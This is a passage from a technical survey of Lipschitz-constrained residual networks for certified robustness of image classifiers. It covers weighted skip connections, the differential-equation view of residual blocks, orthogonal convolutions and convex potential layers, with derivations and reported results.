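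Bounding the Lipschitz constants of a flow and its inverse also restricts which distributions the flow can model. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) describes distributions that no flow with fixed bounds can approximate well. A simple example is data in separate clusters. Gaussian noise fills the whole space and a continuous map cannot split it, so thin bridges of probability remain between the clusters. Making these bridges thinner requires larger Lipschitz constants.

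Schönlieb and Iske (2026), in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows*, show that the fixed bounds are the obstacle, because bi-Lipschitz maps can approximate any probability density as closely as desired if the constants may grow with the required accuracy. Their proof concerns maps in general, not a particular network. They also trained i-ResNets with 100 blocks on two-dimensional data. For a ring of Gaussian clusters, raising the limit on the branch constant from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the error from 0.881 to 0.051, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a set of concentric rings, every ring still had a small gap at a limit of 0.95.

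### Inverse problems and control

Solving an inverse problem means recovering a cause from a noisy measurement, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. One can train an i-ResNet so that its forward pass imitates the blurring and its inverse undoes it. The bound on the inverse then limits how much the reconstruction can amplify noise.

*Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (Arndt and Nickel, 2024) recommends using many blocks with moderate branch constants. Undoing strong blur requires an inverse that can stretch differences greatly. A single block would need a branch constant of 0.999 to allow a factor of 1,000, and a small numerical error could push that constant past 1. Twelve blocks with constants of about 0.438 allow the same factor. In the paper's tests, a 20-block i-ResNet performed about as well as U-Net, a standard network for image processing, while an unconstrained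 residual network did best. The i-ResNet took six to seven days to train, compared with two hours for U-Net, because each training step had to compute the inverse.

Researchers still use the design where they need a guaranteed inverse. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) applies it to inverse problems and finds that 10 to 20 iterations are usually enough. In control engineering, *Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) trains an i-ResNet to predict a system's response to an input signal, then inverts the network to find the signal that should produce a desired response. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) develops bi-Lipschitz models for systems that change over time.

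*Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026) uses invertible residual blocks in a generative model. It scales the weights by upper bounds on the spectral norm, such as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, instead of using power iteration. This can make the branches weaker than necessary, but the limit on their Lipschitz constants does not depend on an estimate that may be too low.

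## Weighted skip connections: averaging the input with the branch

A stack of 1-Lipschitz blocks has a product bound of 1 at any depth, and Brau and colleagues describe composing such layers as by far the most common design. The simplest way to fit a skip connection into it is to replace the sum x + f(x) with a weighted average,

y = a x + (1 − a) f(x),

where a lies between 0 and 1 and the branch f is itself 1-Lipschitz. At a = 1 the block passes its input on unchanged, and at a = 0 it is a plain layer with no skip connection.

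As before, let d be the difference between two inputs and Df the difference between the branch outputs. Then

‖a d + (1 − a) Df‖ ≤ a ‖d‖ + (1 − a) ‖Df‖ ≤ a ‖d‖ + (1 − a) ‖d‖ = ‖d‖,

so the block is 1-Lipschitz. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of Df, so the branch needs no sign condition and can have any number of layers, as long as it is 1-Lipschitz overall.

### What averaging loses

Expanding the square gives the exact length of the output difference:

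‖a d + (1 − a) Df‖² = a ‖d‖² + (1 − a) ‖Df‖² − a(1 − a) ‖d − Df‖².

The first two terms add up to at most ‖d‖², and the third reduces the total whenever Df differs from d. If a is strictly between 0 and 1, the block therefore shrinks a difference unless the branch passes it on unchanged. For example, an averaged block can never be a rotation, even if its branch is one.

Suppose the branch preserves lengths but turns every difference by 90 degrees. With a = 1/2, the block multiplies distances by √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.707. Twelve such blocks shrink distances to 1/64 of their original size, so a certificate computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a safe radius 64 times too small.

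Shrinkage is harmful only when it reduces the differences between classes, and training can limit this by making the branches pass those differences on nearly unchanged.

Another remedy is to give the skip connection more weight in deeper networks. With L blocks and a = 1 − 1/L, the skip connections alone carry (1 − 1/L)^L of the input to the end, which is about 0.35 for 12 blocks and approaches 1/e, or 0.37, as the depth grows. The table shows how much of a distance survives 12 blocks for four simple branches:

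| Branch | a = 1/2 | a = 11/12 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 1.6% | 37% |
| f(x) = 0 | 0.02% | 35% |
| f(x) = −x | 0% | 11% |

The drawback is that the branches now contribute very little. Averaging assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 routes through 12 linear blocks. With a = 1/2, all the weights are equal and a route passes through six branches on average. With a = 11/12, the weighted average is one branch per route. The route that skips every branch has about 35% of the weight, routes through one branch have 38%, and routes through two or more have 26%. If a = 1 − 1/n for n blocks, these shares barely change with depth, and a network of 1,000 blocks still averages one branch per route.

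### Why averaging does not tighten the bound

Dividing an i-ResNet block x + f(x) by 1 + c, where c is the Lipschitz constant of the branch f, gives a weighted average of the input x and the 1-Lipschitz branch f(x)/c. The input has weight a = 1/(1 + c), and the branch has weight 1 − a.

One can also turn an averaged network back into an ordinary one. When a = 1/2, doubling the output of each block gives an ordinary block x + f(x) with a 1-Lipschitz branch, provided that each later branch is adjusted for the accumulated scale. The adjustment divides the branch's input by that scale and multiplies its output by the same amount, which leaves its Lipschitz constant unchanged. After 12 blocks, the margins and the product bound are both 4,096 times larger, so every image keeps the same certified radius. For other values of a, the ordinary branch has a Lipschitz constant of (1 − a)/a.

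For the 12 rotation blocks, the bound is 64 times the true Lipschitz constant with both sums (4,096 against 64) and averages (1 against 1/64). Averaging lowers the bound to 1, but it also shrinks the signal to 1/64 of its original size.

The two versions may still train differently. Averaging keeps the bound at 1 throughout training, but the scores start much smaller. He and colleagues' test of halved blocks suggests that the smaller signal can hinder training.

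### Parseval networks

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making image classifiers less sensitive to perturbations. It replaces the sum of two signals in a residual network with an average whose weights are learned. After every training step, the method moves each weight matrix closer to having orthonormal rows. A training step can also make the averaging weights negative or change their sum, so the method replaces them with the nearest non-negative pair that adds up to 1. For example, 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.3.

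The researchers also trained networks with near-orthogonal weights but ordinary sums, which isolates the effect of averaging. These are their results for 28-layer residual networks, with an attack whose perturbation is about 1% of the length of the image:

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 79.70% | 44.62% |
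| Near-orthogonal, with sums | 95.82% | 78.79% | 81.07% | 49.97% |
| Near-orthogonal, with averages | 96.28% | 81.76% | 80.72% | 55.41% |

Averaging raised accuracy under attack by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, while barely lowering clean accuracy. It made little difference on photographs of house numbers. When the training data also included attacked images, averaging lowered accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-100 from 52.60% to 39.56%.

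These figures do not certify robustness. The attack took a single gradient step, and a more thorough search might have caused more errors. The method also did not hold the whole network's Lipschitz constant at 1, because the weights were only approximately orthogonal and only weight decay constrained the last layer. This looser control probably helps explain the 96% clean accuracy, which is far above that of certified networks.

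### Did early residual networks certify fewer images?

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) combines averaging with convolutions that are orthogonal by construction. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, gives an orthogonal matrix whenever A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). In the paper's residual networks, each block learns its own weight, and a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1.

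Their best-known certified result comes from a plain convolutional network without skip connections. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75.33% clean accuracy and 59.16% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version with three times the width and larger filters reached 61.13% certified accuracy. They say only that they could not improve certified accuracy with residual networks, and give no figure.

They do report how the residual networks stood up to attack. For these tests they normalized the input images, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz bound (to about 4.1 for the plain network). At the same radius of 36/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

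- The plain network had a clean accuracy of 79.87%, and 62.02% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.
- A nine-layer residual network had 81.70% and 71.17%.
- A wider residual network had 82.99% and 73.16%.

The residual networks withstood attacks better than the plain one, but their certified accuracy was no higher. Trockman and Kolter also measured how steeply the scores changed near test images, and found that they changed less steeply in the residual networks. We would expect these results if averaging shrinks the signal, because a network's scores then change less than its bound allows, and the certificate understates its robustness.

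Besides averaging, the residual networks differed from the plain network in how they reduced the image size. They used average pooling, which discards the differences within each patch of pixels, while the plain network kept all the information by rearranging the pixels into extra channels. The averaged design is also unlikely to have been too limited to match a plain network, because a block can learn to put almost all its weight on the branch, which makes it nearly a plain orthogonal layer. Any shortfall is therefore more likely to come from training or from other parts of the architecture.

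The second early work is *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). Its layer uses the matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, and this exponential is also orthogonal. (Both formulas also arise from following a differential equation for a short time.) Singla and Feizi certified plain networks of 5 to 40 layers on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 59.16% with 5 layers to 61.92% with 20, then fell to 54.36% with 40. With an older orthogonal convolution by Li and colleagues, it fell much further, from 58.01% with 5 layers to 38.87% with 40. Without skip connections, even orthogonal layers did not make very deep networks more accurate than shallower ones.

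Singla and Feizi also put their convolutions into standard residual networks, but measured only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. An 18-layer network reached 94.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.10% with ordinary convolutions and 92.38% with the older orthogonal convolution. The choice of orthogonal layer therefore mattered less than in the deep plain networks. They conjecture that skip connections reduce the difference by letting the gradient flow relatively freely.

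Hu and colleagues later wrote that several papers had found lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for residual networks than for plain convolutional ones, and they cited these two. The support is thinner than that suggests, since neither paper reports a certified accuracy for a residual network. Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They trained both kinds of network with 256 channels, using a loss that penalizes the Lipschitz bound, and certified them at 36/255:

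| Blocks | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, residual | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 36.5% | 33.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | Training failed | 33.6% |

The best plain network beats every residual one on both datasets. But the skip connections made training more reliable, and at 12 blocks the residual network is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. Each residual block contains two convolutions where a plain block has one, so the 6-block residual network is about as deep as the 12-block plain one. Of these two, the residual network is about one point better on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points worse on CIFAR-100.

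Averaging cannot explain this gap, because these residual networks used ordinary sums and multiplied the bound by one plus the branch constant at each block. A more likely cause is the triangle inequality, which both designs rely on. As shown above, a sum certified in this way and the corresponding average give every image the same radius. This is an inference, since none of these papers certified the same network once with sums and once with averages.

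### Weighted residuals in transformers

Transformers place a skip connection around every attention layer and every MLP. *LipsFormer* (2023), a transformer for images, uses blocks of the form x + αf(x), where α is a learned weight, and randomly omits branches during training. The skip connection keeps its full weight, so the Lipschitz bound for each block is one plus α times the constant of the branch f. Scaling the branch by α therefore limits how fast the bound grows across blocks but does not stop it.

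In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) use a true average. In a network with N layers, they weight the skip connection by (N − 1)/N and the branch by 1/N, following Large and colleagues (2024). They also rescale the attention layers, since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and cap the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. Their bounds measure the largest change in any single token (a piece of text), so they are not directly comparable with the l2 bounds for images.

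On a small scale the design works well. A three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's plays. At 145 million parameters, on text from the internet, a low bound was much more costly:

| Network | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | None | None | 39.4% |
| Averaged | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Averaged | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
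| Averaged | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last network also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. Without any cap, training of the averaged network diverged.

The bound becomes very large because averaging keeps a block 1-Lipschitz only if the branch is also 1-Lipschitz. With a cap of 16 on each weight matrix, an MLP with two of them can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 256. In a 12-layer network, the bound for each block would then be 11/12 + 256/12, or about 22, and the bound for all 12 blocks would be about 10^16. Attention makes the bound worse because its own bound also grows with the size of the activations.

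The 1/N weight may be part of why accuracy required such large norms. With a cap of 1, the branches can change the signal only slightly, however deep the network is. Raising the cap restores their influence but gives up the guarantee the average was meant to provide. Hu and colleagues had also found that Lipschitz-constrained vision transformers certified fewer images than their convolutional design.

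The true Lipschitz constant of the most accurate network is probably far below the bound of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case, but a certificate has to use the bound.

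## Residual networks as discretised differential equations

Averaging makes a block 1-Lipschitz whatever direction the branch output takes, but it weakens the signal. Differential equations suggest a way to use the direction instead. The equation

dx/dt = F(x)

describes a point that moves with velocity F(x), and its flow is the function that takes each starting point to its position at time t. Most such equations have no solution that anyone can write down, so computers follow the motion in short steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, treats the velocity as constant for a time h:

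x_new = x + h F(x).

An explicit Euler step of size h for the differential equation x′(t) = F(t, x(t)) maps x to x + hF(t, x), which is a residual block with the branch f = hF. A stack of blocks approximates a trajectory of this equation, with depth corresponding to time. Since each block has its own weights, the velocity field F changes over time.

For example, over a step of length h, the exact solution of dx/dt = −x multiplies x by e^−h, while an Euler step multiplies it by 1 − h. With h = 0.1, the factors are 0.905 and 0.9.

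Kaiming He and colleagues designed residual networks without the connection to differential equations in mind. Meunier and colleagues credit the interpretation to several later works, including E's *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017) and Haber and Ruthotto's *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) used the flow itself as the model, with a neural network as F. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry write in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) that such models now underlie many image generators and other generative methods.

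### When a flow never separates two trajectories

Let d be the difference between two trajectories at time t, and let DF be the difference between their velocities. The exact condition for a 1-Lipschitz block was 2 d·Df + ‖Df‖² ≤ 0. Substituting Df = h DF and dividing by h gives

2 d·DF + h ‖DF‖² ≤ 0.

As the steps get shorter, the second term vanishes, so a flow needs only d·DF ≤ 0, meaning that the velocities never push the two points apart. A residual block takes a step of finite length, so its d·DF must also be negative enough to offset the second term.

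The Jacobian J of F shows how fast the points can separate. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2. If the largest eigenvalue of S is at most λ everywhere, then

‖d(t)‖ ≤ e^(λt) ‖d(0)‖.

The proof has three steps:

1. The squared distance changes at the rate 2 d·DF, and DF equals the average of J along the line between the two points, multiplied by d.
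2. The skew-symmetric part contributes nothing. If Aᵀ = −A, then d·Ad = Aᵀd·d = −d·Ad, so d·Ad must be zero. Only S remains, and d·Sd is at most λ‖d‖².
3. The squared distance therefore grows at a rate of at most 2λ‖d‖². This means that e^(−2λt)‖d‖² never increases, and taking square roots gives the result.

Meunier and colleagues prove this for velocity fields that change with time, where the integral of λ replaces λt. They also prove a matching lower bound based on the smallest eigenvalue of S.

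If λ is zero or negative, the flow is 1-Lipschitz for any length of time. The condition is also necessary, because a positive eigenvalue at any point makes nearby trajectories separate along its eigenvector, at least at first.

The theorem can give a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant alone, as the three simple branches from earlier show. Each has a Lipschitz constant of c, so the triangle inequality limits the growth of distances to a factor of e^(ct). Distances do grow that fast under the flow of cx. But the flow of −cx shrinks them by a factor of e^(−ct), and if F turns its input by 90 degrees and scales it by c, the flow is a rotation, which preserves them. The symmetric part distinguishes these cases, with λ equal to c, −c and 0 respectively.

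A strictly negative λ prevents perturbations from growing, but it makes all distances shrink exponentially. When λ = −1, less than 1% of any initial distance is left at time 5, and the margins shrink too. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if λ is negative and F does not change with time, all trajectories converge to a single point. A useful classifier needs directions in which distances barely shrink.

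### Why negative eigenvalues are not enough

Haber and Ruthotto used a different criterion. As Meunier and colleagues describe it, the network should be stable if the eigenvalues of J have negative real parts throughout and F changes slowly or not at all. Meunier and colleagues object that this rests on intuition and is hard to check. It can also fail outright for a certificate. Consider the linear field F(x) = Mx with

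M = [ −1 10 ; 0 −1 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues are −1, but the symmetric part has −1 on its diagonal and 5 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 4 and −6. Two points that differ in the direction (1, 1) therefore start to separate at a rate of 4.

Solving the equation shows that a difference of (0, 1) becomes e^(−t) (10t, 1), which has a length of about 3.7 at t = 1 and falls below its original length only after t = 3.6. The eigenvalues correctly predict that the difference eventually decays to zero, but a network has a fixed depth, and one that stops at t = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of about 3.7.

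The theorem's bound here, e⁴ or about 55, is also loose. It assumes that the difference always points in the worst direction, but the difference soon turns away from that direction.

When the weights vary between blocks, eigenvalues do not even guarantee eventual decay. Suppose the network follows M for one unit of time, then its transpose for one unit, and repeats. Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, but the first step stretches one direction by 3.7 and rotates it into the direction that the second step stretches by 3.7. Each pair of steps therefore multiplies a distance along the original direction by about 13.8, and five pairs multiply it by about 500,000. The criterion therefore requires F to change slowly, but training does not guarantee this.

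### A family of safe flows

One can build a velocity field that always meets the symmetric-part condition:

F(x) = −∇f(x) + Ax,

where f is a convex function and A is skew-symmetric. The first term moves the point downhill on f, as in gradient flow, and the second rotates it. The Jacobian of −∇f is minus the matrix of second derivatives of f. For a convex f, that matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The symmetric part of the Jacobian of F therefore has no positive ones, and the flow is 1-Lipschitz.

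Meunier and colleagues show that a function whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere has zero second derivatives, so the rotation term must be linear, apart from a constant offset.

The family leaves out some 1-Lipschitz flows. Each field in it has the same rotation at every point, but a vortex that spins faster near its centre can also give a 1-Lipschitz flow if it has enough damping. Meunier and colleagues describe finding other ways to build fields with 1-Lipschitz flows as an open challenge.

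### How a discrete step can break the guarantee

A safe flow does not guarantee a safe block. For the rotation term alone, an explicit Euler step changes the squared distance to

‖d + hAd‖² = ‖d‖² + h² ‖Ad‖²,

because d·Ad = 0. The step stretches every difference that A does not send to zero, however small h is. Geometrically, it moves along a tangent to the circle and so ends up outside it.

Shorter steps reduce the error. If Ad is as long as d, each step of length h multiplies distances by √(1 + h²). Twelve steps of length 1 multiply them by 64, as in the rotation network described earlier. Twelve steps of length 1/12 multiply them by only about 1.04, but they turn the input much less.

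A residual block can still compute an exact rotation if its branch pulls the point inwards while turning it. For a 90-degree rotation R, the branch must be Rx − x. The −x term gives the negative dot product that the exact condition requires.

Other numerical methods evaluate F at different points. The table compares them on a pure rotation, where A turns vectors by 90 degrees, and on the strongly contracting equation dx/dt = −3x. All steps have length 1.

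| Method | Where it evaluates F | Rotation: distance after 12 steps | dx/dt = −3x: distance after 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | At the start | 64 | 2 |
| Implicit Euler | At the end | 1/64 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint | Halfway between start and end | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exact flow | Along the whole path | 1 | 0.05 |

Explicit Euler also overshoots on the second equation, although the true flow shrinks distances. For the gradient term, limiting the step size prevents this, and convex potential layers rely on that limit.

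Meunier and colleagues therefore split each block into two steps, one for the gradient term and one for the rotation. If both steps are 1-Lipschitz, so is the block.

For the rotation, the midpoint rule solves x_new = x + hA(x + x_new)/2, which gives

x_new = (I − hA/2)⁻¹ (I + hA/2) x.

This is the Cayley transform that Trockman and Kolter used for their orthogonal convolutions, apart from the sign and scale of A. The change x_new − x equals hA/2 times x_new + x, and a skew-symmetric matrix maps every vector to one perpendicular to it. The dot product of x_new − x and x_new + x, which equals ‖x_new‖² − ‖x‖², is therefore zero, so the transform preserves length. In the table's example, the midpoint rule turns the point by 53.1 degrees instead of the correct 57.3, but a classifier only needs the length to be preserved.

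The exact flow of the rotation is the matrix exponential,

e^(hA) = I + hA + (hA)²/2 + (hA)³/6 + …,

which is the basis of Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolutions. Its first two terms are the explicit Euler step, and each further term corrects the result. Their layer has to cut the series off after a finite number of terms, so it is only approximately orthogonal. For the rotation in the table, two terms stretch distances by 41% and six terms by 0.09%.

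Two orthogonal layers with no visible skip connection therefore accurately follow the same flow that an ordinary linear residual block follows poorly.

### Implicit steps are always safe but costly

The implicit Euler method uses the gradient at the end of the step, x_new = x − h∇f(x_new). To see why this is safe, let d_new be the difference between two outputs and G the difference between the gradients there. Then d = d_new + hG, and

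‖d‖² = ‖d_new‖² + 2h d_new·G + h² ‖G‖².

The dot product cannot be negative when f is convex, so ‖d_new‖ is at most ‖d‖ for any step size. The proof needs no spectral norm and no limit on how steep f is.

The difficulty is that x_new appears on both sides. Finding it means minimising

½ ‖u − x‖² + h f(u)

over all points u. The function that returns this minimiser is the proximal operator of hf. In general, a network with such blocks must solve an optimisation problem at every block, for every image. Meunier and colleagues tried it, but training took prohibitively long and early results were not competitive.

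Some proximal operators are easy to compute, including ReLU and several other common activations (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019, *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*). The paper also uses the standard result that every proximal operator equally averages its input and the output of some 1-Lipschitz function. An implicit step is therefore a weighted skip connection with a = 1/2, and it loses signal in the same way.

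Among Runge–Kutta methods, the standard family that includes Euler, the same unconditional safety requires solving an equation. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, cite a classical result that no explicit method in the family keeps every 1-Lipschitz flow 1-Lipschitz at every step size. Explicit methods can be safe only under further conditions, such as a gradient that is not too steep for the step.

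### Networks from numerical analysis

Sherry and colleagues build residual networks from explicit steps on the gradient term. As the weights grow during training, a step can become too long for the Lipschitz guarantee to hold. The usual remedy is to shrink the weights, but they instead split the step into as many shorter steps as the guarantee requires. The shorter steps all use the same weights, so the network gets deeper without gaining parameters. Their CIFAR-10 classifier started with 15 steps and reached at most 63, and the time for one training pass over 512 images rose from 20 to 83 milliseconds.

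The framework also allows more accurate numerical methods, such as Heun's method, which evaluates F twice per step, and the classical RK4 method, which evaluates it four times. Under the same constraint on the weights, both have the same step-size limit as Euler's method, despite the extra evaluations.

A 1-Lipschitz network can include blocks that expand distances if other blocks contract them enough to compensate. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022) alternate the two kinds in *Dynamical systems' based neural networks*. If one flow contracts distances at a rate of at least μ for a time t, and another expands them at a rate of at most L for a time s, their composition is 1-Lipschitz when Ls ≤ μt.

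For discrete steps, they use orthogonal weights and an activation with slope 1 for positive inputs and 1/2 for negative ones. They bound the Lipschitz constant of a contracting step of length h by √(1 − h + h²), and that of an expanding step of length k by 1 + k. The first bound is smallest at h = 1/2, where it is about 0.866, so the product of the two bounds stays at or below 1 for an expanding step of length up to about 0.155.

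The estimate is looser than necessary. The Jacobian of the contracting step is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − h and 1 − h/2. At h = 1/2 its norm is therefore at most 0.75, which would allow an expanding step of 0.33.

On a small task, classifying points in the plane, networks with both kinds of step were about as accurate as networks with only contracting steps and needed much less integration time, which measures how far the network has to follow the flow. Over 100 runs, the mixed networks had a median accuracy of 98% with a total integration time of 1.84, compared with 97.33% and 19.82 for the networks with only contracting steps.

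Such a guarantee can weaken in practice. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Celledoni and colleagues encourage orthogonal convolutions with a penalty during training, so the convolutions are only approximately orthogonal. They also leave the layers that add channels unconstrained in their main comparison, so a certificate would have to include the norms of those layers.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* proves that a residual network restricted to gradient steps, with suitable linear layers at either end, can still approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

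### Image restoration

A 1-Lipschitz network is also useful for removing noise from images. Many restoration methods apply a denoiser repeatedly. To sharpen a blurred photograph, for example, the plug-and-play method alternates between adjusting the image so that blurring it would better reproduce the photograph and passing the result through a trained denoiser. If the denoiser increases the distance between some pairs of images, the successive results may never converge.

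Being 1-Lipschitz is not enough for convergence, since a rotation is 1-Lipschitz but applying it repeatedly may never converge. The proof that Sherry and colleagues use requires the denoiser to have the form of an averaged block, with some positive weight on its input. Gradient steps strictly within the step-size limit have this form, and so does any stack of them. If each of ten blocks has a weight of 1/2 on its input, the whole network is an average with a weight of at least 1/11 on its input.

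They trained ten-block denoisers on heavily noised photographs from BSDS500. These performed about as well as DnCNN, a standard unconstrained denoiser, but had 369,280 parameters compared with DnCNN's 670,531. All the trained networks slightly outperformed total variation denoising, a classical method that favours images made of flat patches. Heun's method and RK4 gave almost the same results as Euler but took longer to run. This is unsurprising, because the task requires a good final image, not an accurate trajectory.

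When each denoiser was applied repeatedly to its own output, DnCNN's images diverged, while the Euler network's converged. The Euler network also converged in a deblurring test, as the theory guarantees.

Earlier restoration networks had used the implicit step, with orthogonal weights to make it easy to compute. According to Sherry and colleagues, these networks had to be scaled up to match DnCNN, and the scaling broke the guarantee. *Learning Maximally Monotone Operators for Image Recovery* (2020) instead trains a network to represent the result of an implicit step directly. Such a step is an equal average of its input and a 1-Lipschitz function, so training only has to keep that function 1-Lipschitz. The simplest sufficient condition the paper gives for this is a product bound of at most 1.

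The constraint reduced performance more in classification than in denoising, probably because a classifier has to keep similar images of different classes far apart, while a denoiser mostly has to remove differences. On CIFAR-10, Sherry and colleagues' network reached 84.2% clean accuracy, compared with 90.2% for a similar unconstrained ResNet with about twice as many parameters.

### Proved stability and claims of robustness

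"Stable" has several meanings in this literature, and only some are useful for certification. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe Hamiltonian networks, which imitate mechanical systems that conserve energy. With a suitable numerical method, the Jacobian of such a network has a spectral norm of at least 1. This lower bound helps prevent vanishing gradients, but certification requires an upper bound on the norm. On a task with two interleaved spirals, a 12-layer Hamiltonian network and an ordinary ResNet of the same depth classified every test point correctly, while a plain network of that depth classified 51% correctly.

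The method they use, symplectic Euler, updates half of the coordinates first and then uses the new values to update the rest. For a rotation with h = 1, it computes

q_new = q + p and p_new = p − q_new.

One step stretches some differences between points by a factor of 1.62, so the product bound for 12 steps is about 322. But every six steps return each point exactly to where it started, so the true constant after 12 steps is 1. A layerwise certificate therefore cannot be used to show that the motion is stable over time.

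Another group of methods trains networks whose trajectories converge to an equilibrium, so that small perturbations should die out. However, with the matrix M above, a perturbation can grow by a factor of 3.7 before it shrinks, even though all trajectories converge.

Other early work relied on the numerical method itself. *Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (Li, He and Lin, 2020) proposed implicit steps as a defence. Meunier and colleagues report that researchers expected certain discretisations to make gradient-based attacks harder to compute, but offered no provable guarantees. This is a weak defence because these attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful perturbation. If the gradient is misleading or hard to calculate, they can miss a perturbation that a different attack may find. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients, and Huang, Yu and colleagues raised it as a possible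 explanation in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might Be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020).

A Lipschitz bound avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation, whether or not an attack can find it. However, Sherry and colleagues tested their classifier only with attacks and report no certified accuracy. They used 100 gradient steps per image and averaged the accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes:

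| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz blocks | 84.2% | 23.4% |
| ResNet trained on attacked images | 90.1% | 30.4% |

The constrained network was more robust to attacks than the ordinary one, although its training data included no attacked images. The network trained on attacked images was even more robust, but it has no guarantee against a stronger attack.

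All these guarantees also depend on the choice of distance. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees preserves l2 lengths, but it can turn (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), which increases the largest coordinate by 41%. A certificate that limits the change to each pixel separately therefore needs a different condition on F. Celledoni and colleagues extend their method to some other ways of measuring distance, and *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) studies pairs of trajectories in the l1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the coordinates, and the l∞ norm, which takes the largest absolute value.

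## Convex potential layers

The convex potential layer (CPL), introduced by Meunier and colleagues, is a 1-Lipschitz residual block with an unweighted skip connection. It takes an explicit step down the gradient of a convex function and limits the step's length, because too long a step can break the 1-Lipschitz bound. With this limit, the bound holds for any weights that training produces. An implicit step is always 1-Lipschitz, but it takes too long to compute.

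### How long a step can be

The explicit step computes x_new = x − h∇f(x), where f is a convex function called the potential. The potential is L-smooth if its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, which limits how sharply f can curve. Meunier and colleagues prove that if f is L-smooth, the step is 1-Lipschitz for every h from 0 to 2/L.

Let d be the difference between two points x and y, and let G be the difference between the gradients there. The squared distance after the step is

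‖d − hG‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h d·G + h² ‖G‖².

As in the exact condition for a 1-Lipschitz block, the dot product has to offset the last term. Convexity alone guarantees only that d·G is not negative. With smoothness added, there is a stronger inequality, known as cocoercivity:

d·G ≥ ‖G‖²/L.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

‖d − hG‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2/L − h) ‖G‖²,

and the amount subtracted is never negative when h is between 0 and 2/L.

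Cocoercivity is a standard result with a short proof:

1. Define g(z) = f(z) − ∇f(y)·z. This function is also convex and L-smooth. Its gradient is zero at y, so y is its lowest point.
2. The gradient of g at x is G. Because g is L-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/L from x lowers g by at least ‖G‖²/(2L). The lowest value, g(y), must be at least that far below g(x).
3. Swapping x and y gives a second inequality with the same right-hand side. When the two are added, the values of f cancel and d·G ≥ ‖G‖²/L remains.

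Steps longer than 2/L increase distances for some L-smooth potentials. If f(x) = Lx²/2, the step multiplies x by 1 − hL. This sends every point to the minimum at h = 1/L and to its mirror image −x at h = 2/L, and it increases distances when h > 2/L. In the earlier example dx/dt = −3x, L is 3 and the limit is 2/3, so a step of length 1 exceeded the limit and doubled all distances, since it multiplied x by 1 − 3 = −2.

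Smoothness is also necessary. The function |x| is convex, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A gradient step of length 1 moves 0.01 to −0.99 and −0.01 to 0.99, so two points that were 0.02 apart end up 1.98 apart.

A step of 2/L approximates the gradient flow poorly because it can cross the minimum, which the flow only approaches. This doesn't matter for a classifier, because the certificate needs only the Lipschitz inequality.

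### From the potential to the layer

Meunier and colleagues build the potential as a sum,

f(x) = φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + φ(w_k·x + b_k),

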